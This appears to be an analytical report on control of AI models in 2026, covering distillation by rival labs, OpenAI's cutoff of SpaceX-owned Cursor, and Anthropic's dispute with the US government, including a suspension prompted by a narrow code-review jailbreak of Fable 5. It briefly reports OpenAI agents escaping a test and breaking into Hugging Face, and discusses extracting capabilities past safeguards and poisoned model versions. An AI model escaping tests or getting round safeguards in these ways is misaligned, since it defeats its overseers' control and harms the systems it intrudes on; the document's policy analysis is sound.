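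OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber ability. The results support this for a copier that can't do much further training, or one willing to spend heavily on every answer. The support is weaker for the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused, because they can do plenty of reinforcement learning themselves. The visible output, which a provider has to keep selling, may be nearly as useful to them as the hidden reasoning.

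Both companies also warn that a student model learns abilities without the accompanying safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. OpenAI's use of defensive tasks as training material reflects the same concern. A provider can refuse every request for help with an attack and still teach much of the underlying skill by answering requests to fix bugs. This problem is harder than the one Shevlane described in 2022, because a student can learn the capability from permitted answers even when the use controls work perfectly.

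### How much of rivals' progress it explains

Anthropic has claimed that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued in 2026 that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Its case relies largely on disclosures by American developers. Those disclosures are evidence that rivals collected a lot of data, but they don't measure how much the data improved the rivals' models.

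Early research found that training a model on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style without most of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) trained open-weight models of up to 13 billion parameters this way. Human raters judged about 70% of the outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The researchers concluded that an imitator would gain more by starting with a better model.

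Since then, imitators have gained better starting models and better training material in the form of reasoning traces. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces it had produced with its R1 model. The Qwen model scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition that Muennighoff and colleagues used. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning and without R1's examples, which cost more and reached only 47.0%.

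The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, and DeepSeek had access to its full reasoning, so the comparison shows what distillation can do under ideal conditions. DeepSeek also warned that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Distillation can't replace the first stage of training. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion, more than 460 times as many. Exchanges about long programming tasks may contain far more than 2,000 tokens, and good reasoning is more useful per token than average web text. Even so, a company needs its own capable model, and the chips to train it, before Claude's answers are of much use.

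Distillation probably saves strong competitors time and money in the later stages of training, especially on skills such as long programming tasks, where good examples are scarce. MiniMax moved half of its traffic to a new Claude model overnight, which suggests that it found the answers valuable. But no published study compares one of the accused companies' models with a version trained without American models' outputs, so it is unclear whether distillation sped up such a model's development by weeks or by a year.

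Anthropic's October figures may allow a rough test of how much extracted reasoning mattered. If it mattered as much as the company believes, and extraction has really fallen by 90% or more, its rivals' next models should improve more slowly relative to Claude. The test would be weak, because rivals can still use data they have already saved, and other things will change too.

Anthropic also has an interest in attributing much of its competitors' success to Claude, because doing so helps its case for American export controls on advanced chips. It argues, plausibly, that impressive Chinese models wrongly persuade people that the controls have failed, and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

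### The US government's response

American officials had taken up the issue before most of these campaigns became public. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, raised it in January 2025, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, and a House committee took up a bill. The government itself has since accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of systematic distillation.

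The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Anthropic cites this as a warning about distillation, though the assessment does not establish how much of the model's ability came from Claude or any other American model.

The companies have less legal protection against distillation than the word "theft" suggests. According to a commentary from LawAI, a think tank on law and artificial intelligence, a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed against distillation as the companies describe it. One recent lawsuit included such a claim over tricking a model past its safeguards, but observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court could decide. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but if every such breach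 counted as theft, the word would cover almost any customer who ignored a rule.

According to the commentary, the false identities and other tricks that copiers use to get access are more promising grounds for legal action, and could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Such a case would depend on how someone got into the service, and could avoid the question of whether a developer owns its model's answers. The claim would fit the resellers' fake accounts well, but would be much harder to bring against a company that bought its transcripts from a data vendor and never opened an account.

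## Cursor in 2026: a supplier cuts off a competitor's product

In August 2026, SpaceX took over Cursor, a coding tool that had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. Elon Musk had already admitted under oath that xAI, which SpaceX also owns, trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI knew who this customer was and could cancel its contract, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out who was behind the fake accounts that copied their models.

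### From the purchase to the notice

Cursor helps software developers write, edit and review code. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), it first became popular because developers could choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor offered the models as part of its own service, so a single contract with OpenAI covered all the developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor.

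In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase on 14 August, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had competed directly with OpenAI since February, when it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Cursor joined that competition in July, before the sale closed, by releasing Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI unit, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

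OpenAI acted two weeks after the sale closed. Its contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel if the other gets a new owner. Suppliers want such clauses because a new owner may tell a customer's managers to break promises they would otherwise have kept. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, says the clause gave the company only a limited time to cancel. It does not say how long, but the proposed shutoff date, 12 November, was exactly 90 days after the sale closed, so the limit may have been 90 days.

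OpenAI said this was the most notice the contract allowed. It came to 76 days, less than half of the six months OpenAI usually gives before retiring a model. Cursor could keep using the models it already had until the shutoff date, but OpenAI would not supply any new ones. The first new model Cursor would miss was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders "untrustworthy", as CNA's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become an executive at SpaceX, said he was sorry about the decision and was talking to OpenAI to resolve it. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Many developers had also trusted Cursor to be neutral between models, but trusting it became harder once it belonged to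 the maker of Grok.

### The cutoff that never came

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept OpenAI's models in the tool and added the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI did not say what the protections were.

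Cursor therefore never lost the models it had in August. But the refusal to supply new ones kept Astra out of Cursor's own service for about three months. Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor spent the 96 days from the notice to the new agreement not knowing whether they would have to change how they worked.

### Musk's testimony and the ban on building competitors

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. One of its two examples was Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, which OpenAI said had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. OpenAI's notice does not describe that breach.

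The other example was xAI. Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Awesome Agents' *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models* quotes him as saying that xAI had "partly" done so. He was testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the case in May because he had filed it too late.

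Musk's word "partly" doesn't specify how much data xAI used or how much it helped Grok. But his admission is better evidence than outsiders have for the accusations against Moonshot or DeepSeek, because he was speaking under oath about his own company and the admission didn't help him. The accusations against the Chinese companies rest mostly on the American companies' own investigations. Awesome Agents also points out that Musk and other American executives had called the same technique theft when Chinese companies used it.

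xAI had broken a common kind of term. OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on its models' answers, and it noted in August that xAI's own terms were similar. Anthropic has a comparable rule for Claude. A term like this leaves a customer free to build a competing model, as Cursor did with Grok 4.5, as long as the customer does not use the provider's model to do it.

That line is hard to police because a provider can see the answers it sends but not what a customer later uses for training. The line can also be hard to draw. Suppose an engineer at xAI asks an OpenAI model to fix a bug in the software that trains Grok. No answer from OpenAI ends up in Grok's training data, but the engineer has still used OpenAI's model to help build a competitor. A broadly worded term would forbid this, but a narrow one might not.

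OpenAI said it usually relies on custom contracts to make large partners such as SpaceX comply. Much was at stake with Cursor, which could generate a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers on programming, debugging and the use of software tools, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. MiniMax and Moonshot had allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to get similar material from Claude. SpaceX now owned both Cursor, a legitimate source of such material, and a model it could train on it.

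IDC also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. OpenAI acted because of what other companies under the same owner had done and what SpaceX might do next.

### Safety or competition?

OpenAI also gave a reason more related to safety. It said that more capable AI meant it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra within its terms. OpenAI was concerned enough about Astra's hacking abilities that it had recently slowed the model's development, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

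A company worried about hacking has good reason to want to know who is using its model, and an intermediary like Cursor makes that harder. Developers also liked Cursor for its zero-data-retention arrangements. If these covered OpenAI's logs, OpenAI would have had even less evidence when looking for misuse. These concerns are a reason to keep Astra out of Cursor, but a weaker reason to withdraw the older models Cursor already had. OpenAI's notice did not mention any dangerous use of those models there.

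OpenAI told developers they could keep using its models inside Cursor if they opened their own OpenAI accounts. Each developer would then have a direct contract with OpenAI, which IDC thinks could make it easier to trace misuse and enforce the terms. This arrangement fits OpenAI's stated concern about accountability better than it fits a fear that SpaceX would collect the models' answers, because the answers would still appear in SpaceX's software, which could in principle record them.

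IDC describes competition between coding tools as the commercial motive. OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, which shares its name with the model OpenAI withdrew in 2023. Codex and Cursor are both harnesses, the industry's term for software that gives a model the right files, lets it use tools and runs the code it writes. If Cursor could no longer offer OpenAI's models directly, developers who wanted those models in a well-designed harness would have more reason to choose Codex.

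OpenAI's help page recommended Codex as one way to carry on, but it also explained two ways to keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor's own chat. That would be odd advice if OpenAI mainly wanted to drive people away from Cursor. OpenAI was also giving up what Cursor paid it, though some of that money would have come back through developers' own accounts. IDC infers the motive from who stood to gain, but OpenAI would have gained from the cutoff even if its only concern had been Musk's record.

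Distillation by a competitor mainly harms OpenAI financially, but the resulting model can also acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI may have cited xAI's conduct to protect both its business and the public, and its notice does not show which mattered more.

The December agreement makes OpenAI's August explanation harder to accept at face value. OpenAI had said it could not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms, but then it signed another contract with them that included its most sensitive model. Musk still controlled SpaceX, and his companies' record had not changed.

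Better safeguards might explain this, since a supplier that can detect or block copying needs to trust its customer less. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams. But the defences whose results it published in November protect a model's hidden reasoning, while a competitor could also train on the huge number of ordinary answers that a coding tool delivers. To protect those answers, OpenAI depends more on the new contract's limits on outputs, which outsiders can't assess.

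Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report on the reversal, repeats some commercial explanations that TechCrunch presented as guesses and that remain unconfirmed. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and may not have wanted to abandon such a popular tool. SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion, and may have hoped that OpenAI would rent space in its data centres.

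OpenAI probably cared a lot about what happened to its models' outputs, since both the August notice and the December agreement address it. But it was evidently willing to negotiate over the risk.

### What a cutoff would have changed

OpenAI could end its own supply to Cursor, but it did not try to keep its models out of the program altogether. OpenAI described several ways for developers to reach them after the shutoff:

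| Way of using OpenAI's models in Cursor | After the planned shutoff |
|---|---|
| Cursor's own service | Not available |
| The developer's own OpenAI key | Works for chat and agents on the developer's computer |
| An account with Amazon Bedrock, Azure or a similar service | Works for the same features, if the service is compatible |
| The Codex extension | Works in a separate panel, with Codex's own agent |

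A developer with an API key would have paid OpenAI's normal prices on top of any Cursor subscription. The key would not have worked for Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, command-line tool or automated jobs. Someone who occasionally asked an OpenAI model about code would hardly have noticed the change, but a team that relied on cloud agents running on OpenAI's models would have had to move them to another company's model.

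Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget describes this as 5% of customers, which is a different measure, since many more people may have used an OpenAI model occasionally. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, but if he was right, about 95% of developers' model use in Cursor would have been unaffected.

They also had other models. Grok 4.5 came with every Cursor plan, and IDC thought its successor, Grok 4.6, was better at programming than its reputation suggested. Cursor also offered some open models. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that his company would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor". This promise was useful because Anthropic would have needed spare computing capacity to serve developers who switched from OpenAI's models.

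Latitude had been in a much weaker position in 2021, when it feared that OpenAI might shut down AI Dungeon and no other available model wrote stories as well as GPT-3. OpenAI could also cut off Cursor, but the threat was smaller because Cursor's customers could switch to Claude or Grok within the same program.

Even so, OpenAI's models may have been worth more to Cursor than their 5% share of traffic suggests. Developers who chose one when they could easily have used Claude presumably thought it better for that job. A refusal to supply new models also does more damage over time, as the older ones fall further behind. IDC expected the refusal to put pressure on SpaceX to improve Grok and to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic, which also competes with SpaceX.

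### Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

Anthropic had been less accommodating a year earlier. In June 2025 it reduced the access to Claude of another coding tool, Windsurf, because OpenAI was trying to buy the company. Much as with Cursor, a competing developer was about to take over a tool that relied on Claude. But Anthropic did not wait for the sale, which OpenAI never completed.

IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because it needed computing capacity from SpaceX. According to Clubic, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so it had a lot to lose from a quarrel. It may also have seen Grok as less of a threat than OpenAI's models. If IDC is right, SpaceX could count on access to Claude partly because it had leverage that a small company like Windsurf lacked.

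In August 2025 Anthropic also withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI was already a competing developer, so this decision did not depend on a change of owner. Losing Claude threatened OpenAI's business much less than Windsurf's. OpenAI had strong models of its own, while Windsurf sold a service built on other companies' models and became less attractive without Claude.

The law gives customers in Windsurf's or Cursor's position little protection beyond their contracts. Constantin points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers help customers who want to leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exceptions concern dominant suppliers that withhold something a competitor cannot do without. Cursor could hardly have said this of models that handled 5% of its traffic. A tool that relied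 on a single dominant provider would have a better case, but it might lose its customers before a court ruled.

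## Claude and the US government in 2026: disputed terms and an ordered suspension

Like any customer, the US government can bargain over a provider's terms or buy elsewhere, but it can also punish the provider or order it to switch off a model. In 2026 it did both to Anthropic. In February the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of Claude, and penalised the company when it refused. In June an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from all customers.

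### The disputed limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

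For a long time, the department showed no concern about these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two limits.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about someone, and a model could combine them into a detailed account of their life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this. Better models would strengthen the surveillance argument,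 even if Claude became reliable enough that the weapons argument no longer applied.

The department held that elected leaders and the military decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

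Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, makes the argument without relying on either incident. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of something essential to a mission keeps control over lawful military uses of it. The concern is reasonable, because a commander has to know before an operation starts what the equipment will do.

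On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February and again offered to help the department move to another supplier.

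OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could refuse to allow these uses of Claude, but the military could still try them with another company's model.

### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic could do much less to control Claude on a defence system than on its own servers:

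| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on defence systems |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract, backed by monitoring | A contract only |
| Changing or shutting down the model | Anthropic can do it | Anthropic cannot do it |

After Anthropic delivered each Claude Gov model to the department or its main contractor, it had no access to the system. It could not read the prompts or alter the model with a software update. To change the model, it would have had to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before using. If an official had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told the company. It could then have complained about a breach of contract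 or declined to supply the next model.

A contract can still influence behaviour without technical enforcement, because government lawyers and contractors usually try to comply with it. This may explain why both sides fought over the wording.

Refusals that a model learns in training, by contrast, stay with the model file wherever it runs. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and the government feared that this training could affect military work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody suggested that Anthropic had caused the refusals deliberately, but a similar refusal during a military operation could be serious whatever the cause.

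The department's account of the risk changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead supply a "poisoned" new version. A developer could in principle train a hidden flaw into a model, and testing might miss it. But the government conceded that this risk was no greater with Anthropic's technology than with any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

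Claude Gov therefore falls between API-only access and open weights. The public could not download it, but Anthropic had given up most of the use controls that Shevlane describes, because the model ran on someone else's system.

### The supply-chain measures

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with the company. Read literally, this stopped them from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as writing advertisements.

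The formal justification, a four-page risk memo by Michael, was dated 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also moved to drop Claude within days, without waiting for the paperwork. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had an interest in making the damage look large, but a ban covering everyone who sells to the US military could plausibly cost it that much.

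### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws that give the risk similar names but define it differently. Challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
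| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Exclusion lawful, 25 September, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her order may have made little practical difference to Anthropic's military work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that some lawyers thought it did not affect the § 4713 designation. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. In its order, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court described Anthropic's refusal as the reason for Hegseth's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of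 War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on nearly every point. She held that § 3252 deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The department had also said no milder measure would work, without showing that it had considered any.

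She then held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. This argument has some merit, since Amodei had been speaking publicly about AI safety for years and the penalties came only after the refusal. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed out that the government continued to seek Anthropic's help after calling it a threat. In April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

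The appeals court applied a broader law and reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of § 4713 by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive did not matter.

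A military user has good reason to care more about what a product does than why. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading, ordinary safety training could qualify as a supply chain risk whenever the department thinks the refusals go too far. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

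The different wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fail and the other survive. But it doesn't explain why Lin accepted Anthropic's claim of retaliation for its speech and the appeals court rejected it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Anthropic also objects in the petition that Hegseth bypassed the law's provisions for giving notice and allowing a response. The majority had treated these failings as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

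The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. Until the court acts, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic remains unlawful under Lin's ruling.

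Neither court required the department to accept Anthropic's terms or Anthropic to drop them. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier. Anthropic still decided what it would agree to sell, but it could not prevent a powerful customer from making a refusal very expensive.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes the letter as an export control directive that cited national security authorities.

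Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not order it to cut off Americans. The company said this was necessary to ensure compliance and did not explain further. The likely reason is that a provider usually does not know its users' nationality, and nobody could have added a check for hundreds of millions of people in one evening. An American company may hold the account, while the person using its app could be from anywhere. Even OpenAI's identity checks cover the person who verifies an organisation, not everyone who later uses its software.

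Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, describes reports that the warning came from Amazon, which also sells access to Claude. According to RANE, Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, which raised fears in the White House that China could use the model.

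Anthropic's account is much less alarming. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak.

Requests like this are hard to judge because a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker wants to find the same flaw. The important question is whether the technique would also have worked on serious, unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence that it would. The company distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the government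 had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the company could not be sure it knew everything the government did. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to play down the problem.

Anthropic believes that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and monitors users so that it can stop attacks quickly, which is why Fable 5 has a 30-day retention rule. Its broader objection was that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model. That would follow if the government applied the same standard to every model, but officials might reasonably be stricter with a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

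Mythos 5 returned to selected partners on about 26 June, before the version with more safeguards came back. A short list of known organisations is much easier to check than the general public, and defenders had an urgent use for the model. The whole suspension ended after about 18 days. During it, other customers could still use Anthropic's remaining models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

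Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The directive's legal standing is uncertain because remote users never receive the model itself.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Commerce Department's rules, sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. So is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a model's weights count as controlled technology, a company may need a licence to let a German engineer work on them at its San Francisco office. A rule announced in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule.

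When a German customer in Berlin sends Fable 5 a question, however, the weights remain on a server and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. By the same reasoning, answering questions with a model would not export the model.

The government could respond that some answers contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted component, and that sending them abroad could be an export. But this would justify blocking only those answers, not harmless ones such as a cooking recipe. The department can also require a licence by writing to a particular company about a particular risk, and some of its rules restrict services that Americans provide to foreign military or intelligence users. It is doubtful that these powers cover every foreign national. Anthropic's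 statement did not name the regulation the government was using, so readers could not check whether it applied.

The strongest argument for covering remote use is that a law covering only model files would miss much of the danger. Shevlane distinguishes between a model as a file and a model as a tool. Traditional export law mostly controls the movement of files and goods, but a foreign hacker who wants to break into a power company needs only the tool. An API would provide most of what the hacker could get from the weights, without the expense of running them. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use of controlled technology, especially advanced chips, under export law, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

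Anthropic complied with the directive while objecting to it, and 18 days is very little time to get a court to settle a new legal question. Export controls are also harder to challenge than the supply-chain measures were. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Lin used to strike down a decision as arbitrary, so a company would have to argue that the government had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers.

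### Why a recall worked

The government could suspend Fable 5 with one letter because every request passed through systems that Anthropic controlled or could close off. Customers did not have to cooperate or know about the order beforehand. This arrangement lets a developer cut off any customer, so a government can cut off all of them if the developer obeys its order.

If Anthropic had published the weights, an order could have stopped it from distributing them but could not have stopped people from using copies they already had, including in countries where American law has no force. Export rules would also have helped little, because they generally do not cover lawfully published technology and software.

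Claude Gov shows that a recall can fail even when the weights are not public. Anthropic could not shut down a model on the Defense Department's systems, so an order addressed only to Anthropic would not have stopped it. The department or its contractor would have had to switch it off. A government that wants to be able to recall a model therefore has reason to care where the developer installs it, as well as whether the weights are secret.

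A recall also leaves behind whatever the model has already produced, such as the code that Fable 5 wrote for customers before the suspension.

### The case for a public power to suspend

A private company should not be the only judge of whether its product is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic makes money from Fable 5 and had decided that its safeguards were good enough. Governments can also have intelligence about hackers that a developer lacks. If a model did give attackers a new ability, waiting months for a full hearing could let them use it widely, so there is a good argument for letting a government act first, with a review afterwards.

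Anthropic accepts much of this. While objecting to the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Outside oversight is also one answer to the objection that API-only access concentrates power in a few companies.

The events of 2026 give reasons to worry about handing that power to the executive branch without such a process. The June letter gave no detailed reasons, and an error could have deprived hundreds of millions of people of a model they relied on. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the suspension did little for security, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 instead. Less than three months before the letter, Lin had temporarily blocked the administration's earlier measures against Anthropic, and she later found those measures retaliatory.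 There is no public evidence that the June order was also retaliatory. But a government that can shut down a product without explanation can put pressure on a company that criticises it, and outsiders may be unable to tell when it does.

The appeals court's ruling shows why judges may not be much of a check on the government. They tend to defer to officials on national security, especially during a conflict, and the majority excused missing procedures, reasoning that Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway. That reasoning gives officials little incentive to hear the other side once they have made up their minds.

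A better law could still allow a fast suspension but require officials to give the developer written reasons and technical evidence within a few days. Independent experts would repeat the alleged jailbreak and compare the results with those from other available models. The suspension would end automatically unless a court extended it. Some evidence would have to stay secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the experts and the court could see it in private.

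Officials can also intervene before a model's release. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as a restricted preview, reportedly at the government's request. The restriction probably caused much less disruption than the suspension of Fable 5, because the public did not yet depend on the model. But officials can be even harder to hold to account for an informal request than for an order, because the developer may feel unable to refuse and the customers who have to wait have no published decision to challenge.

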